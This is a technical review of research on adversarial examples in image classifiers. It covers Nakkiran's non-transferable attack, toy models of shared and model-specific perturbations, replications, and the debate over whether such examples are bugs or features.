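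Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 using targeted PGD with 100 steps and L∞ budgets of increasing size, and counted only successful attacks. At small budgets, a sizeable share of the adversarial examples were bugs, meaning that they exploited blind spots in the model. Beyond a certain budget, most of them changed features of the data. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a blind spot often takes a smaller perturbation than changing a real feature. They think gradient attacks favour real features when the budget allows both, because those features had the most influence on the loss during training.

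A second check supports the same conclusion. At a budget of 16/255, the attacked model still gave the target label 95.1% of the time after the adversarial images went through the same kinds of random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes as the training images. The pattern it responds to is therefore unlikely to depend on exact pixel values.

If this is right, PGD leaks real features because they are usually the easiest thing for it to find when the perturbation budget is large enough, and a new classifier should learn less from a dataset built with a very small budget. It also suggests that an attacker would have to deliberately steer the search away from those features to avoid the leak. Crawford and colleagues expect some leakage even then. They see bugs and data features as the ends of a continuous range, with many perturbations containing some of each.

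## How to build adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran's attack looks for a perturbation that fools the attacked model while other classifiers trained for the same task still give the correct label. This steers the search away from features the classifiers share.

### What the gradient contains

Suppose PGD pushes a photograph of a dog towards "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue background, so Nakkiran thinks it plausible that the gradient makes the dog picture bluer. Any classifier that has learned the same association will respond to the extra blue. But the gradient also depends on the attacked model's own weights, which depend partly on its random initialization, and there is no reason to expect other classifiers to respond to that part. Nakkiran pictures natural images as a surface within the space of all possible images. PGD follows both the shared part of the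 gradient, which runs along the surface towards real planes, and the part specific to the attacked model, which points off the surface.

A short calculation shows why the shared part matters for transfer. For a small perturbation δ, the loss of a new classifier g changes by about δ·∇ₓL(g). An L2 attack on f makes δ parallel to f's gradient, with length ε, so the change is about

ε · ‖∇ₓL(g)‖ · cos θ,

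where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attack should therefore transfer well when g has steep gradients and when they point the same way as f's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, reached the same two factors by a linear approximation and confirmed them on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. They add a further factor, the irregularity of the attacked model's loss. An attack on a very irregular model can settle in a dip that would not be there if the same model had been trained on different data.

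The part that models share need not be large. When Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of their five ImageNet networks, they found them almost at right angles to each other for most images, which fits how rarely the target labels transferred. But when Liu and colleagues attacked four of the networks together, looking for one perturbation that raised the average probability of the target class, the fifth network gave the target label in 11% to 46% of cases. These perturbations were somewhat larger than the single-network ones, but making the single-network ones larger had not helped. Attacking several models at once evidently finds what they have in common. Nakkiran uses an ensemble for the opposite purpose, to build examples that do not transfer.

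### A toy model with four inputs

The following example has invented numbers, chosen so that the shared and peculiar parts are easy to see. The label y is +1 or −1, each input is normally distributed, and the inputs vary independently once y is known:

- x₁ has mean y and standard deviation 1;
- x₂ has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05;
- x₃ and x₄ have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, whatever the label.

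With an L2 budget of 0.3, x₁ is a robust feature, x₂ is useful but not robust, and x₃ and x₄ are pure noise.

The attacked model has weights (1, 40, 40, 0) and a new model has weights (1, 40, 0, 40). Both have learned the two real features, but each has accidentally put weight on a different useless input. When y is +1, each model's score has a mean of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The score falls below zero about 5% of the time, so each model is about 95% accurate.

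We now attack examples with label +1. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so PGD moves each example 0.3 along the attacked model's weights. This lowers x₁ by 0.005, and x₂ and x₃ by 0.212 each. The attacked model's score drops by 17, to an average of −12, and it misclassifies more than 99.9% of the examples. The new model gives x₃ no weight, but the change in x₂ alone lowers its score by 8.5, to an average of −3.5, and it misclassifies 88% of them.

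The two models agree on x₁ and x₂. If the attacker cancels that shared part, only x₃ is left to change, and the attacker can use the whole budget on it. The attacked model's score then drops by 12, to an average of −7, while the new model's score does not change.

| Share of examples misclassified | Attacked model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 5% |
| PGD | over 99.9% | 88% |
| Shared part cancelled | 99% | 5% |

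The 5% in the last row is just the new model's ordinary error rate. The attack is now slightly weaker on its own target because it can no longer use x₂.

### The loss and the update step

Nobody can read off the shared part of a deep network's gradient from its weights, as in the toy model. Nakkiran estimates it with an ensemble of classifiers f₁, f₂ and so on, for instance copies of the same design trained from different random starting weights. He then minimises

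L(f, x, y_target) + meanᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term is the loss of an ordinary targeted attack, which is small when the attacked model f predicts the target class. The second term is small when the ensemble still predicts the original class y. For the dog picture, the sum is lowest when f predicts "plane" and every member of the ensemble predicts "dog".

The search is the same as PGD except for the gradient. If xₖ is the image after k steps, the next image is

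xₖ₊₁ = Π_ε( xₖ − α · ( ∇ₓL(f, xₖ, y_target) + meanᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵢ, xₖ, y) ) ),

where α is the step size and Π_ε is the projection onto the ε-ball. The L∞ and L2 versions treat the combined gradient as PGD treats an ordinary one.

The two terms do not cancel at the start, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as a classifier becomes confident in the label used in the loss. The ensemble is already confident that the original photograph shows a dog, so its term contributes almost nothing and the first step is close to an ordinary PGD step. That step makes the picture a little bluer. If this lowers the ensemble's confidence in "dog", the gradient of its term grows and later steps remove the blue. The term has much less effect on the peculiar part, which hardly changes the ensemble's predictions, so the image can keep moving in that direction until f is fooled.

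The step sizes allow this correction. Nakkiran's ten steps add up to two and a half times the budget for L∞ and twice the budget for L2. An attack with only enough steps to reach the edge of the ball would have less chance to undo its early moves.

Nakkiran also mentions a more direct variant, which subtracts the ensemble's gradient towards the target:

−( ∇ₓL(f, x, y_target) − meanᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵢ, x, y_target) ).

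This removes the part of f's gradient towards "plane" that the ensemble shares. In the toy model it would cancel x₁ and x₂ at the first step if the models were equally confident. Nakkiran says, without explaining why, that it works well for small ε but that the main loss is easier to optimise for larger ε. One likely reason is that the variant's loss has no lower limit. Once f predicts "plane", its own gradient fades, but the ensemble's gradient towards "plane" stays strong while the ensemble gives that label a low probability. The remaining steps then lower that probability further, which gains nothing. The main loss can't fall below zero, and its ensemble term fades once the ensemble is confident of the right answer. The main loss is also low only if the ensemble predicts "dog", whereas the variant's loss can be low if the ensemble predicts "cat".

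Averaging over several classifiers makes the attack take more computation, but it largely cancels out their individual peculiarities. Suppose the toy ensemble consisted of the single model with weights (1, 40, 0, 40). Subtracting its weights from the attacked model's gives (0, 0, 40, −40), so the attack would use as much of its budget on x₄ as on x₃ and would fool the attacked model only 88% of the time. With ten members that each rely on a different useless input, each of those inputs has an average weight of only 4, and the success rate returns to 98%.

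### How often the examples transfer

Nakkiran trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the model to attack and ten more, from fresh random weights, as the ensemble. He then measured how often another ResNet18, not used in the attack, classified the adversarial examples as the target class.

| Budget | Attack | Success on the attacked model | Transfer to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
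| L∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's loss | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's loss | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Because the attack on the original model succeeds almost as often as before, a weaker attack can't explain the drop in transfer.

Even 0.8% overstates the attack's effect, because it includes the new model's ordinary errors. A classifier that is 95% accurate mislabels 5% of photographs, which would put about 0.6% in each of the nine wrong classes if the errors were spread evenly. This baseline is rough, because real errors are uneven (cats are easier to confuse with dogs than with trucks). But 0.8% is close enough to it that the L∞ perturbations may hardly move the new model towards the target class. The L2 figure is about three times the baseline, so a little of the shared part probably remains at that larger budget.

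The examples also fail to fool new classifiers, which Nakkiran calls perhaps surprising. The loss only requires the ten ensemble members to keep their answers, so the attack could have satisfied it by exploiting a weakness common to all classifiers except those ten. In terms of the toy model, ten networks are apparently enough to reveal most of what an eleventh would share with the attacked model, at least when all of them have the same design and training data.

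Ordinary PGD would not have found such perturbations by chance at Nakkiran's budget of 8/255. In the test that Crawford and colleagues used to identify adversarial bugs, only 0.2% of successful PGD examples at that budget changed the ensemble's average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, compared with 39.6% at 3/255.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the construction with ResNet-50s and 100 attack steps. They averaged the ensemble's outputs before computing the loss, whereas Nakkiran averaged the losses, which penalises a single fooled member more heavily. For example, if nine members give "dog" a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.01, the mean loss is about 0.47, but the loss of the mean probability is only about 0.11. The replication still worked, and at a budget of 16/255 the attacked model assigned the target label to 98.1% of the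 examples.

They then put these examples through the random flips, crops and colour changes that nearly all ordinary PGD examples had survived. Only 3.9% kept their target label, and 85.7% went back to their original one. This supports Nakkiran's diagnosis. Training on flipped and cropped photographs encourages a network to use patterns that survive flipping and cropping, and other networks trained the same way should find similar ones. Once the attack removes these shared patterns, what remains seems to depend on exact pixel positions and colours.

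### Subtracting the shared part once

Before Nakkiran's work, *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network* described an attack meant to deceive an adversary's classifier but not a friendly one, for use on a battlefield where both are present. On handwritten digits, the attack fooled the adversary's classifier every time, and the friendly classifier made no mistakes. But the attack was designed around that particular friendly classifier, so this result is little evidence of how classifiers the attacker has never seen would respond.

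An earlier method by He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, did aim at unseen classifiers. It takes the perturbation apart after the attack has finished:

1. Train ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and attack one of them in the ordinary way, without a target class. Call the perturbation Δ.
2. Attack the average of the other nine, starting from the same image. Because no single network's accidents dominate the average, this perturbation, S, should contain mostly shared directions.
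3. Subtract from Δ its projection onto S. The remainder is at right angles to S and should be peculiar to the attacked network.

He and colleagues tested the whole perturbation, the shared piece and the remainder on the attacked network and on five ResNet18s used in neither attack, counting any wrong label as success. The whole perturbation fooled the attacked network 68.3% of the time and the other five 46.7% of the time. The shared piece fooled them 63.7% and 59.5% of the time, and the remainder 60.2% and 20.3%.

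This is good evidence that a perturbation has two such parts, and it comes from a different procedure than Nakkiran's. The separation is much less clean, though. The 20.3% and 0.8% figures are not directly comparable, because one counts any wrong label and the other only the target label, and because He and colleagues trained their networks for just ten epochs. But their method is also limited because it subtracts one fixed direction at the end, while a deep network's gradient changes as the image moves. Nakkiran avoids this by recomputing the ensemble's gradient at every step. When He and colleagues doubled their budget, the remainder fooled unseen networks 40.0% of the time, as one would expect if a single direction describes the shared part less well over longer distances.

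More networks gave a cleaner separation. With three networks instead of ten, the remainder fooled unseen networks 29.2% of the time, and with five, 24.6%. Subtracting slightly more than the full projection also helped, and the gap between the attacked network and the other nine was widest at 1.2 times the projection. The extra subtraction pushes the image slightly back towards the answer the other networks should give. Nakkiran's ensemble term does something similar whenever it corrects an earlier step.

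### Other architectures

Nakkiran's classifiers were all ResNet18s, so "shared" in his experiment means shared by networks of one architecture. Horace He and colleagues found that some of what such networks share is specific to their architecture. They took the shared part of the perturbation, removed whatever also fooled three other architectures, and repeated this with each of the four architectures as the starting point. The remainder fooled unseen networks of the starting architecture 37% to 45% of the time, and the other architectures 26% to 30%.

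Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, tested what happens when the ensemble does not match the model it is supposed to represent. Their loss has the same shape as Nakkiran's. It adds up the losses of the models to be fooled and subtracts those of the models to be protected, with an adjustable weight on each. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts, and its L∞ budget of 32 brightness levels is four times Nakkiran's. In one set of experiments they attacked a ResNet-50 and tried to protect a VGG-16, using various networks to represent the VGG-16 in the loss. The VGG-16 was fooled at these rates:

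| Network protected in the loss | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 74.8% | 50.3% |
| The VGG-16 itself | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| A retrained VGG-16 | 5.8% | 26.3% |
| VGG-11 and VGG-19 together | 20.0% | 32.9% |
| VGG-19 | 30.7% | 37.7% |
| VGG-11 | 41.8% | 39.9% |

The attack fooled the ResNet-50 at least 95% of the time in every row. Protection is nearly complete when the attacker has the actual model, and it weakens as the substitute becomes less like that model. Even the row for the retrained VGG-16 may overstate the protection, because Wang and colleagues made the substitute by resetting the final layer and training further, rather than starting from entirely new weights. The substitute helps much less on ImageNet, which they attribute to larger differences between complicated models.

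Despite these figures, Nakkiran's examples probably would not fool classifiers of other designs, such as a VGG-16, though he did not test this in his experiments. His ensemble has the same design as the attacked model, so it should cancel both the features that most classifiers use and those particular to ResNet18s. Other ResNet18s probably share any feature that a VGG-16 shares with the attacked ResNet18. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the ensemble represented a model of a different design from the one under attack, and two substitutes could easily miss a feature that the ResNet-50 and the VGG-16 shared.

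An attacker can also build such examples without the gradients of either model. Wang and colleagues used a third network to make a large number of perturbations and recorded whether each one fooled both of two other models, neither, only the first or only the second. They then trained a separate classifier for each image class to predict this outcome from the perturbation alone. The classifiers were right 91% to 92% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Wang and colleagues then altered perturbations until the classifier predicted the outcome they wanted. The resulting attack is much weaker than one that uses gradients, but it fooled the attacked CIFAR-10 model 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the class, and the protected one only 12% to 18%.

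### Copies of the attacked model

A perturbation that fails on independently trained classifiers may still work on models derived from the attacked one. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) uses this to detect stolen models. Someone who can query a classifier can train a copy of it on images labeled with its outputs. The owner wants test images to which such copies assign a particular wrong label, but models trained independently on the true labels do not.

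Lukas and colleagues score a candidate image by multiplying the share of copies that give it the target label by the share of independent models that don't. An image that gets the target label from 90% of the copies and 10% of the independent models scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They trained 18 copies and 18 independent models on CIFAR-10, optimised a loss built on this score, and kept only images that scored at least 0.95. These images perfectly separated new copies, including ones the thief had trained from scratch, from new independent models, but they failed against a thief who used adversarial training.

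Some of the model-specific part of a perturbation also works on any model trained on the attacked model's outputs, even when those outputs are for unperturbed images. The model-specific part therefore does not depend on one exact set of weights, which is consistent with Wallace's account of distillation.

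## What a new classifier learns from the non-transferable dataset

Nakkiran repeated the fixed-shift experiment on CIFAR-10, with PGD and with his own loss, under both norms. The last column is the remainder.

| Budget | Adversarial examples | True-label accuracy | Shifted-label accuracy | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% | 35.9% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Non-transferable | 2.5% | 75.9% | 21.6% |
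| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% | 39.5% |
| L2, 2.5 | Non-transferable | 2.8% | 70.8% | 26.4% |

The new classifiers learned a good deal from the non-transferable examples. They sorted more than 70% of unseen photographs into the right groups but gave each group the wrong name, labeling dogs "frog" and frogs "horse". As a result, their accuracy on the correct labels was far below the 10% expected from random guessing.

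The 2.5% could still include a few photographs that the classifier recognised by a hidden pattern. A rough check is to compare the true label with the other wrong answers. (The true label counts as wrong here because the classifier was trained on shifted labels. If it goes by what the image shows, it labels a dog "dog" only when it mistakes the dog for a deer, the class before.) The L∞ classifier missed the shifted label on 24.1% of test images. If those misses were spread evenly over the nine other labels, each would get 2.7%, and the true label got 2.5%. For L2, an even spread would give 3.2%, and the true label got 2.8%. The true label came up no more often than the average wrong answer, so there is no sign that these classifiers learned the target-class patterns. By contrast, for the L∞ classifier trained on PGD examples, an even spread would put 6.6% on the true label, and it got 23.7%.

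### Different settings and a replication

Nakkiran's PGD figures are lower than the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. His L2 budget was five times theirs, he took 10 steps instead of 100, and he attacked a ResNet18 instead of a ResNet-50. A larger budget should allow more of the hidden pattern, so the drop probably has another cause, possibly how the new classifier was trained. After a grid search over training settings, Ilyas and colleagues trained theirs on the fixed-shift CIFAR-10 images without random flips and crops. Nakkiran does not report whether he did the same.

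These differences do not affect Nakkiran's main comparison, because he changed only the loss within each norm. But they matter for Engstrom and colleagues' argument that the new classifier relies more on the hidden patterns than on the visible objects. His L∞ classifier relied more on the visible objects, even with ordinary PGD, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Whether a network trained on PGD examples relies more on the hidden patterns therefore depends on the attack and the training settings.

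Crawford and colleagues repeated the training experiment with ResNet-50s and added a random-target version, which Nakkiran had not tried. They report true-label accuracy only:

| Dataset | PGD | Non-transferable |
|---|---|---|
| Random-target | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Fixed-shift | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The main finding held up in the replication. Its fixed-shift figure of 7.8% is below chance but about three times Nakkiran's. The replication used four networks in the ensemble where Nakkiran used ten, and its version of the loss penalizes the attack less for fooling a single member, so the images may have kept slightly more information about the target class. The new classifier may also have been less accurate and scattered more of its answers across the classes. Shifted-label accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

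### The same experiment in the toy model

The four-input model from the previous section shows how a classifier learns different things from the two datasets. The model has only two classes, so the fixed shift gives every example the opposite label, t = −y. The classifier is a linear discriminant. It weights each input by how far the input's average moves with the label, divided by the input's variance, so inputs that separate the training labels cleanly get large weights.

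| Input | Average × t, PGD | Weight learned | Average × t, non-transferable | Weight learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (robust) | −0.99 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ (useful, not robust) | 0.11 | 45 | −0.1 | −40 |
| x₃ (noise the attacked model uses) | 0.21 | 85 | 0.3 | 120 |
| x₄ (noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PGD reverses the average of x₂, which pointed to the original class before the attack and points to the new label about as strongly afterwards. The learner therefore gives x₂ a positive weight, which is correct for ordinary data. It gives x₁ a weight with the wrong sign, because no permitted perturbation can reverse x₁, but this hurts accuracy less than x₂ helps. On ordinary data with correct labels, y times the learner's score has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 4.9, which gives an accuracy of 76%.

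The non-transferable attack does not change x₁ or x₂, so both still indicate the original class, while the label is the other class. The learner therefore associates both with the wrong class. Its average is now −5 with a standard deviation of 6.4, and its true-label accuracy is 22%. Because there are only two classes, its shifted-label accuracy is the remaining 78%.

That 22% comes from x₃, not from any knowledge of the true classes. x₃ is the most reliable clue in the training set but pure noise everywhere else. A learner that ignored it would get about 1% of the true labels right. Something similar may have happened on CIFAR-10. A network that learned only the visible objects should reach a shifted-label accuracy close to the 95% that ResNets reach with correct labels, but Nakkiran's networks reached 71% to 76%. They may have relied partly on a pattern that is specific to the attacked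 model and absent from ordinary photographs. With ten classes, most of the resulting errors would be labels that are neither true nor shifted, and most of the networks' errors were of this kind.

### Missing patterns or added ones

Nakkiran titled this experiment "Adversarial Examples With No Features". He means that the perturbations contain no target-class features a classifier can learn from, since the images themselves still show dogs. But his experiment does not rule out another explanation for the low true-label accuracy.

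The second term of his loss is small when the ensemble is confident of the original class. Suppose the attack is turning a dog into a "frog". It can keep the ensemble confident of "dog" by leaving out frog patterns or by adding dog patterns. In the fixed-shift dataset, any added dog patterns would be labeled "frog", so the new classifier would learn to associate them with the same wrong label as the visible dog. Some frog patterns might then remain in the images but be outweighed by the visible dog and the added dog patterns.

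The attack takes full-sized steps under either norm, even when the gradient is small. Once the attacked model is confident of "frog" and the ensemble is confident of "dog", both of their gradients are small, and the direction of the next step depends on which is stronger. If the ensemble's is stronger, the attack moves the image a full step towards "dog" for almost no gain. It seems quite likely that the attack uses some of its budget this way.

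In the toy model, if the attacker moves x₂ by 0.1 back towards the original class and uses the rest of the budget on x₃, true-label accuracy falls from 22% to 10%. A low score in the fixed-shift test can therefore mean that the attack removed the target class, strengthened the original class, or did some of each.

Testing with random targets partly settles this. With random targets, added dog patterns would be as useless for predicting the label as the visible dog, so they wouldn't compete with leftover frog patterns. If the images still contained frog patterns of any strength, a new classifier should learn them, as it does from PGD images. Crawford and colleagues got 11.3% accuracy on this test, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The target-class patterns are therefore almost entirely gone, rather than present but overridden by original-class patterns. However, the test can't show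 whether the attack added original-class patterns, because accuracy would be 10% either way.

Nakkiran's gradient-subtracting variant looks like the natural next comparison, because the original label does not appear in it. It turns out to be a poorer control than it looks. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class t, taken with respect to the classifier's raw class scores, is

p − eₜ,

where p is the list of class probabilities and eₜ is a list with a 1 for class t and 0 elsewhere. The variant steps up this gradient for the ensemble. That lowers the score for "frog" and raises the other scores in proportion to their probabilities, and as long as the ensemble is nearly certain of "dog", almost all of the rise goes to "dog". To remove the target class without strengthening the original one, the attacker would have to subtract the gradient of the ensemble's raw "frog" score alone. Neither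 Nakkiran nor Crawford and colleagues report training a classifier on images from the variant or from this stricter form.

A more direct test would be to make non-transferable perturbations with random targets, move each one onto an unrelated photograph, and label the result with the original class of the image the perturbation came from. If a classifier trained on these photographs could recognise ordinary images, the perturbations would have to contain original-class patterns. Neither paper includes this test. For now, the evidence supports the claim that the perturbations contain hardly any target-class patterns a new classifier can learn, which is narrower than saying they contain "no features".

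### Two worlds, and a claim to be in both

The dispute over bugs and features starts from two explanations of why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, called World 1 and World 2. In World 1, overfitting or some other accident of training leads a classifier to give weight to something that does not help on new images, like x₃ in the toy model, and an attacker exploits it. In World 2, the attacker reverses a feature that does help on new images, like x₂. A new classifier can learn something useful from the attack only in World 2.

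Nakkiran accepts that PGD examples belong to World 2 but disagrees that we have to choose between the two worlds. His own examples behave as World 1 predicts, so he concludes that both worlds are real and that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them".

He also says that bugs are abundant. His attack supports this in the sense that it finds one near almost every image, though ordinary PGD hardly ever finds them at his budget.

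### Black and white squares

Nakkiran supports his claim with an artificial dataset in which, he argues, World 2 is impossible. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is all white (every pixel +1) or all black (every pixel −1). He adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel. The label is the image's colour, but 10% of images have the opposite label.

A simple classifier that averages the pixels and checks the sign is extremely robust here. Every pixel of a white square is at least 0.9, so an attacker who can change each pixel by less than 0.9 can't make the average negative. The classifier still disagrees with the 10% of labels that are wrong, as it should. The pixel noise is unrelated to the label, so brightness is the only useful feature to learn.

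Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these squares for 20 epochs, until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel, which is 1/200 of the distance from black to white, then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The simple classifier can withstand a perturbation 90 times larger.

His explanation is that the network learns the right rule first and damages it later. A network trained for only one epoch was robust. But about 1,000 of the training squares have the wrong label, and fitting them means labelling one white square "black" and others "white" when they differ only in faint noise. To do that, the network's output has to change very steeply, so a small change to the input can easily push it across a boundary. Both the wrong labels and the pixel noise are necessary. If every label were right, there would be nothing to memorise, and without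 pixel noise all white squares would be identical, so no network could give them different labels.

Engstrom and colleagues call the squares a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, which theorists had already proved. They also conclude that vulnerability can't come from the architecture and training method alone, because the same kind of network does not become vulnerable when trained on squares with correct labels. Their original paper has a more realistic example of the same point. In it, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to hold mainly the patterns an adversarially trained model uses, then trained a classifier on them in the ordinary way. It classified 21.9% of test images correctly under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, while a classifier trained on the original images got none right.

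It is less clear how much we can learn about photographs from the squares. Nakkiran reports no transfer test for them, so we don't know whether two networks trained on the same mislabelled squares would be fooled by the same adversarial examples. Overfitting is a plausible source of his non-transferable CIFAR-10 examples, but the squares are only evidence that overfitting can produce adversarial examples, not that it produced those.

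### What the two sides disagree about

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never denied that bugs exist. They list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not mean to make, and they thank Nakkiran for pointing out that readers might naturally misunderstand them. The misunderstanding is easy to make because the paper's title states that adversarial examples are not bugs. Its introduction is nearly as strong, calling vulnerability a direct result of models' sensitivity to features that generalise well. Ilyas and colleagues now concede, in a footnote that cites Nakkiran's construction, that vulnerability can have other causes.

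They do defend the claim that fixing bugs will not get rid of adversarial examples. As long as some useful features are non-robust, a network with no bugs from training would still learn them, and an attacker could still reverse them. Nakkiran's results don't contradict this, and they also support the claim that a network prevented from using non-robust features could still be open to attack because of bugs specific to that network.

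So the two sides accept each other's experiments. But Nakkiran rejects the other side's definition of a non-robust feature, and they still disagree about which cause matters more.

The evidence favors features over bugs as the main reason that networks are vulnerable, at least for the larger perturbation budgets that most experiments use. Standard PGD produces perturbations that transfer and that a new classifier can learn from about real classes. To get any other kind, Nakkiran had to train ten extra networks and add a term to the loss. If bugs were the main reason, one would expect them to be easier to find. The case for features is much weaker for very small budgets, where Crawford and colleagues found that a sizeable share of PGD examples are bugs.

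### Separate remedies for bugs and features

Crawford and colleagues also provide evidence that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses, because a training method can reduce one without changing the other. They plotted the loss around individual adversarial examples and found that bugs lie in narrow, steep dips, while examples that change real features lie in areas about as smooth as those around ordinary photographs. This fits Nakkiran's account of the squares, in which steepness caused the problem.

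They then tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 3/255, the share of successful attacks that barely changed the shared features fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the features became no more robust. The average L2 perturbation needed to change them was 0.38 both with and without the method, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

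The method also improved overall robustness only slightly, raising accuracy under attack at 3/255 from 3.7% to 7.5%. Presumably, most attacks that could no longer use a bug used a feature instead, as Engstrom and colleagues had predicted for anyone who fixed only the bugs.

### Superposition as a third explanation

A more recent proposal, by Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, does not fit neatly into either world. It starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A network can store more features than it has neurons if few of them are active at once, but their directions then have to overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates the features it overlaps with, and an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at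 once so that their small effects on the intended feature add up.

On this account, a new classifier can learn from mislabelled PGD images because the perturbations combine many features that are useful in themselves. Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in small networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In ResNet18 they could measure superposition only indirectly, and the results suggested that robust versions have less of it. They think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks.

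*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) argues that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible cause. In its toy task, a network with as many hidden dimensions as classes did not need to overlap features, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and PGD's perturbations pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps.

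Their account suggests how an attack could use good features and still look like a bug. When the inputs in the toy task were unrelated to one another, networks with different random starts arranged the same features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. A perturbation that depends on one network's arrangement would have little effect on another network, even if both had learned the same useful features. Some of Nakkiran's examples could be of this kind, though neither group tested his construction. If they are, "bug" would describe the arrangement and not the features.

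There is little evidence for this on CIFAR-10 so far. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effects on classes it did not target. The correlation was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Nakkiran attacked a ResNet18, which normally has 512 dimensions at that point, so overlap between the ten classes themselves probably explains little of his result. The network's earlier layers have many more features to fit in, though, and may be more crowded.

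## Why transfer and learnability go together

Nakkiran's loss favors perturbations that don't change the predictions of ten other networks. It has no term for what a new classifier learns from the images. Yet when the perturbations stopped transferring, new classifiers also stopped learning the target classes from the images. Ilyas and colleagues had already proposed an explanation of transfer that predicts this. They argued that classifiers trained separately on the same kind of data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so an attack that reverses those features will fool all of them.

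Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Two classifiers trained from different random starting weights have little in common except their data. If both respond to the same faint pattern in the same way, they must have learned it from the data.
2. An adversarial example that transfers with its target label contains a pattern to which both classifiers respond.
3. That pattern therefore predicts the target class in ordinary images. A new classifier that trains on many such examples, labelled with their target classes, can learn the pattern and use it on ordinary images.
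4. Conversely, if a perturbation contained a useful pattern, other classifiers would have learned that pattern too, and the perturbation would fool them. A perturbation that does not transfer therefore contains nothing useful to learn.

Step 4 needs two assumptions that the other steps do not. One is that classifiers trained on the same data all learn the same useful patterns. We can show what happens if they don't by adding a fifth input, x₅, to the four-input toy model. It has the same mean of 0.1y and standard deviation of 0.05 as x₂, but only the attacked model gives it any weight, again 40. An attack that moves x₅ alone by 0.3 fools that model about 80% of the time and doesn't affect any other. But in a random-target dataset made with this attack, x₅ would be the only input correlated with the label. A new classifier would therefore learn to use x₅, which alone classifies 98% of ordinary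 examples correctly.

Something like this could happen with photographs, but there is good evidence that it rarely does among networks of one design. If ResNet-50s often missed useful patterns that other ResNet-50s had learned, new classifiers would have learned some of those patterns from Crawford and colleagues' non-transferable random-target dataset, but they scored barely above chance.

The other assumption, that a pattern strong enough for a new classifier to learn from is also strong enough to fool an existing one, is false in general. A perturbation fools a classifier only if it pushes the image across a decision boundary, but a new classifier learns from thousands of perturbations together, so each one can be too weak to change an answer. For example, a new classifier can learn from the robust features that leak into random-target datasets even when PGD fails to change the attacked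 model's answer. A perturbation that fails to transfer can therefore still be useful for learning. Nakkiran's loss goes beyond preventing transfer by also penalising perturbations that merely lower the ensemble's confidence.

### Five architectures and one added dataset

Ilyas and colleagues tested the link by changing the learner. They took the fixed-shift dataset made with a ResNet-50 and trained five different architectures on it. For each architecture they compared two numbers:

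- its true-label accuracy after training on the fixed-shift dataset;
- how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a classifier of the same architecture that had trained on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The architectures that were easier to fool also learned more from the dataset. The same relation held in the appendix, which counts an attack as successful only if the second classifier gives the target label. This criterion matches step 2 better.

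The comparison has only five data points, so a correlation would need to be above about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% test of significance. Even if the two measures were unrelated, they would rank the five architectures in the same order one time in 120. The accuracy figure also doesn't isolate how well an architecture learns hidden patterns. In a fixed-shift dataset, the visible object competes with the hidden pattern, so an architecture that relies heavily on visible shapes would score badly even if it could learn every hidden pattern. Repeating the comparison with random targets would remove most of that competition.

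In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues added his non-transferable dataset to the plot and reported that it "fits neatly onto the trendline". This is encouraging, but the original five points share one set of perturbations and differ in the architecture that learns from them, while Nakkiran's comes from a different attack on a different model, with a larger budget and fewer steps. The hypothesis covers both kinds of change, but a line fitted to differences between architectures is not evidence about differences between attacks. His point also lies close to zero on both axes, so most rising lines that pass near the origin would fit it.

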